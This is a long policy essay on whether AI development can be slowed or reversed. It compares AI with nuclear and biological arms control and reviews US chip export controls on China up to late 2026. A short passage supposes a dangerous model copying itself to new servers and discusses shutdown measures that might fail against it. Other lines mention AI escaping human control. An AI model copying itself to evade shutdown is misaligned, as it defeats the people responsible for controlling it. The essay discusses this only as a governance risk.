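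South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons mainly for political reasons. The government had wanted them partly to draw in Western help if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Some observers suspect that the white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Cost was probably a minor reason, since the programme was small and cheap by nuclear standards.

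South Africa's nuclear disarmament is a less encouraging example for the United States and China, because South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour and disarmed when the main threat it feared was fading. It also kept its highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, and resisted later American requests to give it up. Its weapons designers still had their skills, so a later government could have rebuilt the weapons much faster than its predecessor had built them.

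### Could the world forget how to build a nuclear bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that humanity could partly "uninvent" the bomb, because some of the skills needed to design it would eventually be lost as their holders died. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down as an equation or a blueprint, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people pass on by example or acquire through practice. If designers stopped work for about two generations, their successors would have the textbooks and drawings but would have to reinvent much of the craft.

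The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos is one piece of evidence that building an atomic bomb took more than solving its theoretical problems. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about six physicists could solve those problems. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Much of the extra work was engineering. For instance, the staff had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and to set them off at almost exactly the same instant. They used more than 20,000 castings in 18 months of tests.

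Copying a bomb was also slow. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* notes that Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The comparison is unfair to the Soviet scientists, who also had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war. Nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken.

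MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs with up to a million lines of code, but still considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured yield. They said they had to make up for the programs' limits with judgement learned from nuclear tests. Iraq had bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software before 1991. Its engineers had produced at least five bomb designs, but none was ready to build, and a shortage of skilled people was one of their main problems.

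MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several objections to their own argument. The designers had a motive to stress the role of judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on testing. Some of the skills would survive in other work, such as running nuclear reactors or shaping explosives for mining. Knowing that a bomb is possible also makes it easier to build one. French officials concluded from Britain's first test in 1952 that the job was easier than they had thought. And a state that already had the uranium or plutonium might settle for a crude weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, suggested building part of one from two steel mixing bowls. Teller dismissed the idea of a secret garage bomb as a myth, and Taylor later took a more cautious view.

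Later events support both sides. Around 2000, American engineers found that they could no longer make Fogbank, a classified material used in a 1970s nuclear warhead. Recovering the process took years, partly because their predecessors had not known that an impurity in the original ingredients mattered. But North Korea, though poor and isolated, went from a feeble first nuclear test in 2006 to a very powerful one in 2017.

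The need for unwritten skill therefore slows a weapons programme but does not prevent one. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to friction, which would give other states more time to notice that someone was rebuilding a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi would still want nuclear materials controlled and governments persuaded that they were safer without the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues for "unmaking" the whole weapons complex, including its materials, institutions and skills.

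### Reversing the use of AI

Reversing AI could mean ending its use, removing the capacity to build and run it, or erasing the knowledge behind it. Organisations stop using particular systems fairly often. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined why developers drop AI systems by searching a public register of AI incidents for responses such as "scrapped" and "withdrawal". It excluded systems that their owners later brought back. But an organisation that drops one system usually keeps its staff and computers and can adopt another the following year.

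Withdrawing AI from a whole economy would be much harder. Barnett expects withdrawal to become more disruptive as businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI, so he would let people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. The cancelled technologies are a limited guide because few people depended on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a global halt, concedes that comparable technologies often had only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful before progress would have to stop.

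### Reversing the capacity to build it

Governments can shut data centres and destroy chips. In one respect, this would be easier to make permanent than nuclear disarmament, because a hidden stock of chips would gradually become less useful without new supplies. Chips fail or fall behind newer ones within years, whereas highly enriched uranium remains usable for longer than any government is likely to last. Barnett nevertheless considers the wide spread of chips difficult to reverse, because some would be in secret sites or in countries that refused to cooperate.

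MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument probably fits chipmaking better than any other part of AI. Barnett calls it one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature. Engineers at a few companies hold much of the skill, so a country that closed its best factories for twenty years could not simply reopen them. But advanced factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, so most of the engineers would keep practising if governments banned only AI chips.

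### What happens to models that people have already downloaded?

Knowledge would be the hardest part of AI to undo. In 2017, researchers at Google published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind most current language models. So many people have copies of that paper and of later ones that no government could collect them all.

An open-weight model is even harder to undo than a published method. Anyone with the model's file and a few suitable chips can run it without understanding how the company trained it, whereas a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium and a workshop. A ban on further training would therefore leave the best downloaded models in use unless governments also controlled small groups of chips.

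A model is easier to eliminate if it has been kept private, but its deletion would still be hard to prove. Barnett notes that ordinary training puts the model on many chips at once and saves many intermediate versions. The developer might also secretly extract a copy from supposedly secure hardware. If a company had shared the model with only a few others, the authorities might be able to stop it spreading, but they could not rule out other copies. Barnett considers a release almost impossible to reverse once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

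A dangerous model that could copy itself to new servers would be even worse. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. These measures might still fail, because some data centres are protected against the pulses.

Downloaded models limit how far AI development can be reversed. Their users can adapt them and find better ways to run them, but training a much more capable successor would normally take far more chips. If governments controlled the large data centres, they could still slow the development of more capable models while older ones stayed in circulation.

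### Can AI tools replace unwritten skill?

Training a frontier model also takes practical skill. In 2022 researchers at Meta published their log from training a large language model. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team changed settings by hand when training became unstable. Companies keep much of what they learn from this work private. A country that broke up its AI laboratories would lose some of this experience, and new laboratories could not recover all of it from published papers.

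AI tools that write code and run experiments make that loss of skill less serious. A novice can ask a model to write a training program, run it, find the error and try again. Small experiments may take minutes, whereas the staff at Los Alamos had to cast and fire real explosives. Iraq's engineers still needed skill to operate the equipment they had bought, but an AI tool can also explain what to do next. Anyone with a copy of the model file can still use its skills after human experts retire.

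Good tools can still make people overconfident. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that American weapons designers came to trust their computer programs more during the voluntary pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated the effect of ageing on some weapons. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they relied on small experiments to predict the results of a large training run, which is too expensive to repeat many times. Human judgement about which runs are worth the money would therefore still matter until models learned to judge this too.

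Dependence on AI tools could also make a reversal more durable. If engineers leave most programming to models for a decade, fewer of them will be able to manage without one. If a government then shut down the models, restarting would take longer than it expected. But this would work only if nobody had kept a capable model, and each release of a better open-weight model makes that less likely.

Barnett warns that nobody knows how to tell in advance which model will be able to drive AI research by itself. A government that wanted to keep the option of stopping would therefore have to act before such a model existed, when it could not yet be certain that stopping was necessary.

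## Does AI resemble the technologies that were restrained?

Rival states have mostly accepted limits on a weapon when they could do without it or could easily tell whether the other side was cheating. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) calls these conditions desirability and feasibility. Germ weapons were easy to give up, but compliance was hard to check, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. Limits on battleships, which were valuable but easy to count, held for more than a decade. AI could fail to meet both conditions, since governments badly want it and a model is easy to copy and hide, though how far it falls short depends on what a treaty would limit.

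### Why would an honest state refuse inspectors?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse arms control because inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also learn how to attack. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look anywhere. A workable deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

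In their model, a state that cheats has a chance p of completing the weapon in each period. Let G be what it gains from having the weapon, k the cost of a period's work, and S the most it can gain from the deal compared with having no deal. If we ignore the discount on later payoffs, deterring cheating requires a chance of detection in each period of at least (pG − k − pS) / ((1 − p)S). Suppose G is 50, S is 10 and a month's work costs 0.1. If cheating has a 1 percent chance of success each month, a 3 percent monthly chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 5 percent, the chance of detection must be 20 percent. With AI, better algorithms could raise p, and the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage would raise G.

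Sometimes spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough that the parties need no inspectors. Otherwise a state has to admit inspectors, who may also see other things of military use. If they would not, Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because under perfect monitoring neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

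Iraq shows what can happen when weapons inspections would reveal more than a government thinks it can safely disclose. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

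Negotiators can sometimes reduce this problem. For the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will respond once it detects cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States typically doesn't respond, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, even excellent inspections would do little to deter cheating.

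### Can outsiders tell a weapon from a civilian product?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two factors to explain why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on things like the product's size, how it is made and how quickly it could be converted. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it has many uses, an inspector looking for one banned weapon may also learn about many other things.

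| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Warships, combat aircraft |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, AI |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart by looking, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses and is mostly kept in its own buildings, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states let inspectors in.

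Biotechnology had few uses until the molecular biology revolution, which Vaynman and Volpe date from 1953. The same equipment can now make vaccines or germs for weapons, and companies use it throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but can't safely allow them. They put AI in the dead zone too and expect attempts to control military AI to fail.

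They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of which AI systems those states have. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be little help against an AI system that had escaped human control.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart over time. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, partly because military rockets and space rockets looked alike and used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s the military rockets were in silos, which made an agreement without inspectors possible. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. In 1978 the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one.

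### How AI compares with nuclear and biological weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | Very high | Low for major powers | High in hacking, possibly decisive later |
| **Commercial value** | Modest, mainly electricity | None for the weapons, very high for biotechnology | Very high |
| **Capable actors** | Nine states have them | Many states, perhaps small groups | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
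| **Visibility of production** | Fairly high for uranium and plutonium | Low | High for large training runs, low for algorithms |
| **Speed of change** | Slow | Moderate, faster with genetic engineering | Very fast |
| **Danger to the builder** | Accidents and retaliation | Leaks and epidemics | Loss of control, though people dispute the odds |

AI has the military appeal of nuclear weapons and the civilian usefulness of biotechnology, and no government has had to give up both at once. The small number of companies that can build frontier models is much more favourable to restraint, but running those models is not limited to so few.

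*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) makes a similar comparison on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable than the successful arms control cases on most of them. It also gives the governance of AI breakthroughs the worst score on an index of coordination problems that includes climate change and nuclear weapons. A computer has checked the index's arithmetic, but the underlying ratings are Dasdan's own judgements.

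Superintelligence could endanger whoever builds it, a danger with few precedents. Katzke and Futerman point out that nuclear weapons need people to use them, whereas superintelligence could act by itself. The closest parallel may be the fear that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leading physicists, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. The physicists calculated that it wouldn't happen and went ahead. AI developers have no comparable calculation of the risk, so a government can believe whichever estimate suits its plans.

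### Would a limit on frontier training be easier?

Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism is about military applications of AI. They excluded manufacturing methods and components such as microprocessors from their data because these are not weapons in themselves, so the data don't test whether AI training can be limited. Lamberth and Scharre think a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that limits on some applications or on computing hardware are possible.

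A limit on frontier training could apply to everyone, so inspectors wouldn't need to know whether a model was for an army or a hospital. This would make the agreement easier to check than a limit on military models alone, but the economic loss would be larger. Coe and Vaynman raise the same idea in a footnote about the years between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have made it much harder for any of them to build a tank force in secret, but they would also have had to do without cars and lorries. A limit on training would do less economic harm because people could keep using existing models, though they would give up whatever the next ones could have done.

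Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, power and cooling, so it can leave evidence before the model is finished. But the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. They might also see a data centre's security systems, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). A limit on training therefore largely avoids the problem of telling military from civilian use, but much of the risk of spying remains.

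How easily governments can check a limit also depends on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting computing power as a stand-in for limiting capability directly, which it describes as preferable. It would monitor even training runs small enough for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to finish in about a week. Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of the number used in a frontier run and are much easier to hide. A limit on only the largest runs would be far easier to check, but it would miss more of the dangerous progress. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer a question.

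### How much can the historical cases prove?

Researchers who study only successful restraint can make it look easier than it was. Vaynman and Volpe avoid the most obvious form of this mistake by including failed negotiations and all 24 weapons technologies that fit their definition. These make 29 cases because some technologies changed category. But Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, already knowing how the negotiations had ended.

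They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory. They expect no agreements in its category, but they say the convention's lack of effective verification fits the theory. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

Another objection is that states gave up things they hardly wanted. Only two of the 29 cases fall in Vaynman and Volpe's most favourable category, and one is early space technology. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues say the two states had largely lost interest in doing so. This leaves long-range missiles as the only demanding test of that category. The National Institute for Public Policy argues more broadly that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. If that is right, a technology that is easy to inspect could still be impossible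 to control.

Nobody knows what would have happened under different conditions, either. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not threatened Saddam's hold on power. Their argument assumes that American leaders mainly wanted to end his weapons programmes, but Coe and Vaynman themselves say those leaders had been trying to remove him for years. Treaties can also get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway.

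Both theories deliberately leave out much of politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone works out how to enforce it. Vaynman's later book, published in 2026, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's summary. The two theories are therefore better at identifying obstacles than at predicting whether rivals will agree.

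### Why AI may be harder than any precedent

Emery‑Xu and colleagues distinguish between how deeply a technology changes a field and how many fields it changes. Nuclear weapons transformed war but little else, while early information technology changed many industries slightly. The researchers expect AI to bring deep change across many fields, which gives states more to lose by holding back. They also quote a claim by Henry Kissinger and his co-authors that no earlier technology was at once dual-use, easy to spread and potentially very destructive. Emery‑Xu and colleagues reply that some biotechnology is all three. That precedent offers little encouragement, because the ban on germ weapons has a poor record.

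Inspections could also destroy the value of what they examine. An army can still use its shells after a rival has counted them, but if it reveals the security flaws that its hacking tools exploit, the rival can fix those flaws.

AI also makes inspections more revealing. Daley points out that the tools used to detect a forbidden training run can reveal other secrets in the same records, and better tools may extract more from them years later. A cautious state would therefore hand over less. Its rival would then be less sure that it was complying and would demand more access, which would make the first state more worried about spying.

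The last difficulty is that a single violation could matter a great deal. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power less than they would under a ban. If the next generation of AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, one hidden training run might be enough to gain it. A limit just below that level would need nearly perfect monitoring, even though both sides would still have powerful AI.

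### Where AI may be easier

Frontier AI depends on a few chip makers, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. Biological weapons have no comparable bottleneck. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think governments may find it easier to regulate AI's physical infrastructure than that of earlier transformative technologies, including nuclear weapons.

Companies rather than armies build most frontier models, and courts can fine or restrain a company in ways they can't restrain a foreign state. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be safer when civilian firms own the sites and the country has a free press, because the sites hold fewer military secrets and outsiders already know more. This applies better to the United States than to China, but it will apply less well to the United States as the Pentagon adopts more commercial models and runs them in the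 same data centres. Satellites moved from Vaynman and Volpe's best category to their worst by the 1970s, as armed forces and companies found more uses for them.

A limit on future training wouldn't require either side to destroy anything it already relied on, unlike the treaties that scrapped battleships and missiles. Fear of losing control of AI could also make restraint more attractive than it was for most earlier weapons. Most of the other features that make AI easier to restrain would disappear if many more countries learned to make advanced chips, or if better algorithms let developers train frontier models on a few hundred of them.

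## Can governments slow AI by controlling the supply of chips?

Chips for training AI models are usually made in a Taiwanese factory, using Dutch machines and Korean memory, and sold by an American company. Few companies can do the work at each step, so a few governments could cut off most of the world's supply by refusing export licences. The United States has tried this against China since October 2022. That effort is the best available evidence on whether a state can slow AI by restricting hardware, although the United States has been trying to slow China's AI development while speeding up its own.

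### Who controls each step?

| Step | Who dominates | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, with Nikon and Canon in older types | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon; Huawei in China | United States, China |
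| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Mainly the United States |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Wherever the data centre is |

Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with light. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that factories need to make the most advanced chips economically. It has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019. Older machines can make fairly advanced chips, but with more steps and more defects. Japan and the Netherlands began restricting exports of the more capable older machines in 2023.

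The United States also claims authority over many foreign products through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. Every leading chip factory uses tools from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so Washington can forbid a sale from Taiwan to China even if the chip never enters the United States. In December 2024 it used this power to stop both Korean and American companies from selling high-bandwidth memory to China. This memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

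Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than half of the world's AI computing power. Google is expanding quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* series that Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding about 71 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. One of the largest data centers, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts.

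AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In the United States, utilities, state regulators and local councils can each delay a new data center. China builds power stations much faster, so its main shortage is chips.

How soon a cut-off would slow AI depends on the step it targets. A lithography machine can run for decades, so refusing to sell new ones would keep factories from expanding but would not shut them. Stopping the sale of finished chips would work sooner. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that global computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so about three-fifths of it was less than a year old. Only cutting the electricity or ordering owners to switch off their machines would affect chips that customers already have.

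### How the American rules changed

The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China, which could calculate quickly but had slower connections. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the test of connection speed with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

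Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the new limit but could move data to and from memory faster than an H100. This made it poor for training but good for inference. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

The second reversal that year came in May 2025, when Trump's officials said they would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in January, in its last days. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of some model weights, and industry and several allies had objected. Trump's officials promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one.

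On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. China may receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers do, so it could get up to a third of the two countries' combined supply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

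Under the January rule, officials would still refuse by default if a Chinese company wanted the same chips for a site outside China, even though Americans can monitor such a site more easily. But Chinese companies didn't need to buy chips abroad, because they could rent them. The rules restricted where chips went and who bought them, so a data centre in Malaysia with a local owner could sell computing time to a Chinese developer.

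On 31 May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as the trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain. Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned, and BIS (2026) told data centres acting in good faith that they could keep using the chips they had.

On 16 November, as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' renting of AI chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than the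 10,000 or more chips in a frontier training run. Linked data centres count as one when applying the limit. Existing sites above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

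Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes technology threats before meeting Chinese leaders, and that the Commerce Department was under pressure for failing to stop smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after admitting to an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 in an inquiry into the diversion of chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders did not settle the dispute over chips at their meeting.

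This record makes the controls hard to judge as a policy for slowing AI. The US government banned, allowed or taxed sales of different chips, or rewrote the rules for them, depending on trade talks, lobbying and scandal. In 2026 it treated selling one chip as good for American security, after deciding in 2024 that the same chip was too dangerous to sell.

### What China has done in return

China dominates the mining and refining of several minerals that chip factories and weapons makers need. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after the US restricted memory chip exports to China. It extended the licence requirement to seven rare-earth metals in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs, and some car factories outside China soon ran short of magnets.

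In October 2025 China announced a much wider rule requiring foreign companies to get its permission to sell goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The rule resembled the American one on foreign products. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce, and China suspended the rule for a year. Later meetings extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Ng. Each country can therefore interrupt the other's supply of important goods, which limits how far either can tighten its controls without risking retaliation.

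China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips that the US government was willing to let them buy. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that its H20 chip contained hidden controls, which Nvidia denied. In September officials reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. They later told operators of new state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips.

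Beijing chose not to buy every chip on offer, giving up some speed in AI development to help Huawei and other domestic suppliers. This counts against the idea that a state in strategic competition always picks the fastest route to the best model. It doesn't mean that China wants AI to develop slowly, because the aim was to avoid depending on a rival that could cut off supplies later.

China's own chips are still a weak substitute for foreign ones. China's leading chip factory, SMIC, makes advanced chips with older lithography machines, so many come out faulty. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In 2025 it introduced a system of 384 chips that had nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent but used about four times as much electricity. A Chinese prototype EUV machine reportedly produced light that year but had not made a working chip. Research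 summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* found that China remains more exposed than the United States to an interruption in the chip supply.

### How far has this slowed China?

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These figures are based on where the chips went, so China's share excludes a data centre in Malaysia whose customers are Chinese.

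The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed ones. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

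Having seven times as many chips as a rival may put a country less than a year ahead. Suppose that both countries' chip stocks grow 2.6-fold a year and that better methods triple the useful work each chip can do every year. Each country's effective computing power then grows 7.8-fold a year, so a country with a seventh as much is about eleven months behind. If methods improve tenfold a year, it is about seven months behind. National totals are a crude guide to individual models, and Chinese developers may be better or worse at using the chips they have. But the estimate is close to the lag that Epoch AI measured.

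The controls account for only part of that lag. American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do, so China would probably have had fewer chips anyway. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China is expanding this practice to get round the controls. So the controls have probably delayed China's progress at the frontier by months.

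Chip controls may have a larger effect on what China can do with a model than on whether it can build one. A developer with fewer chips can serve fewer customers, run fewer experiments and put fewer AI agents to work on research. These limits will matter more if AI does a growing share of AI development.

Smuggling has reduced these effects by an uncertain amount. According to Stewart, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run if one developer had them all, but fewer than Nvidia sells in a typical week. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* connects a larger sum, more than $7 billion in Nvidia sales to China, to Huang's personal ties. Reuters says that billions of dollars of restricted chips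 also went to overseas data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department failed to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Do the controls delay China or make it self-reliant?

An essay in the Cairo Review argues that the controls have backfired. It points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China and to DeepSeek, which made strong models despite the restrictions. It also estimates the disruption will cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and cut into their research budgets. According to the essay, even Eric Schmidt, who helped promote the idea of an AI race, now more or less admits that the controls have failed.

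DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against chip controls than it looks. The company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export limits. Its success is better evidence about that badly drawn rule, which BIS tightened in October 2023, than about what a developer could do under a strict one. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it could get unlimited computing power. Clark is not a neutral judge, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has lobbied for strict controls.

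Both sides can be right, because the controls can hold China back now and still help its chip industry later. Chipmakers need years to learn to make good chips, and the controls can bring Chinese ones customers and government money that they would not otherwise have had. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and the State Council was already complaining about the lack of high-end chips in its 2017 plan. Selling China H200s would not have ended that ambition. Beijing has also tried to stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, which weakens the argument that sales would reduce their spending on Huawei's.

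The controls might hold back Chinese chipmaking for as long as Dodge and Hochberg hope, but so far a lead of several years in chips has produced a lead of only several months in models.

### Slowing China without slowing AI

Nobody has yet used the chip supply to slow AI worldwide. Sevilla writes in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the supply of computing power. So if a Chinese company cannot buy a chip, somebody else will. The world's computing capacity would fall only if losing Chinese sales left chipmakers with less money or less reason to expand.

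American policy openly favours domestic buyers. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must show that a sale to China will not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity from chips for the United States. BIS (2026) said in its statement on the November rule that the country was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The White House has meanwhile tried to speed up permits for data centres and power lines. China restricts purchases of foreign chips, but its local governments have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese ones.

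US controls on chips have restrained China, but they have also driven the race by giving Washington a reason to think it can win and Beijing a reason to hurry with its own chips. If the United States slowed down while keeping the controls in place, they could give it more time before China caught up, but so far it has used its lead to go faster.

To slow everyone, the same governments would have to limit how many AI chips factories make, or how many chips anyone may gather in one place. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could together impose such limits on most of the supply, and they could promise China more chips, or threaten it with fewer, as part of a bargain. But chip companies are among the most valuable businesses in several of these countries. Their governments have agreed to lose Chinese customers, but it would be much harder to get them to agree to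 lose customers in general.

Using the chip supply chain against China also conflicts with using it to slow AI everywhere. The more chips Washington denies China, the harder China works to replace every foreign supplier. If it succeeds, no coalition of other countries could limit the world's supply without Beijing's consent. An agreement to slow AI could therefore make more use of chip controls if it were reached early.

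### Why does a cap on chips weaken?

Even if governments agreed to stop all production of AI chips, better algorithms could let the existing chips do more. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a fixed stock of chips can do as much after t years as g^t times as many chips could at the start. With g = 3, that is nine times as many chips after two years.

Such a freeze would still slow progress, because the chip stock would otherwise have grown too. The table compares how long effective computing power takes to rise tenfold if the chip stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and if it stops growing. The efficiency rates span the range Barnett reports.

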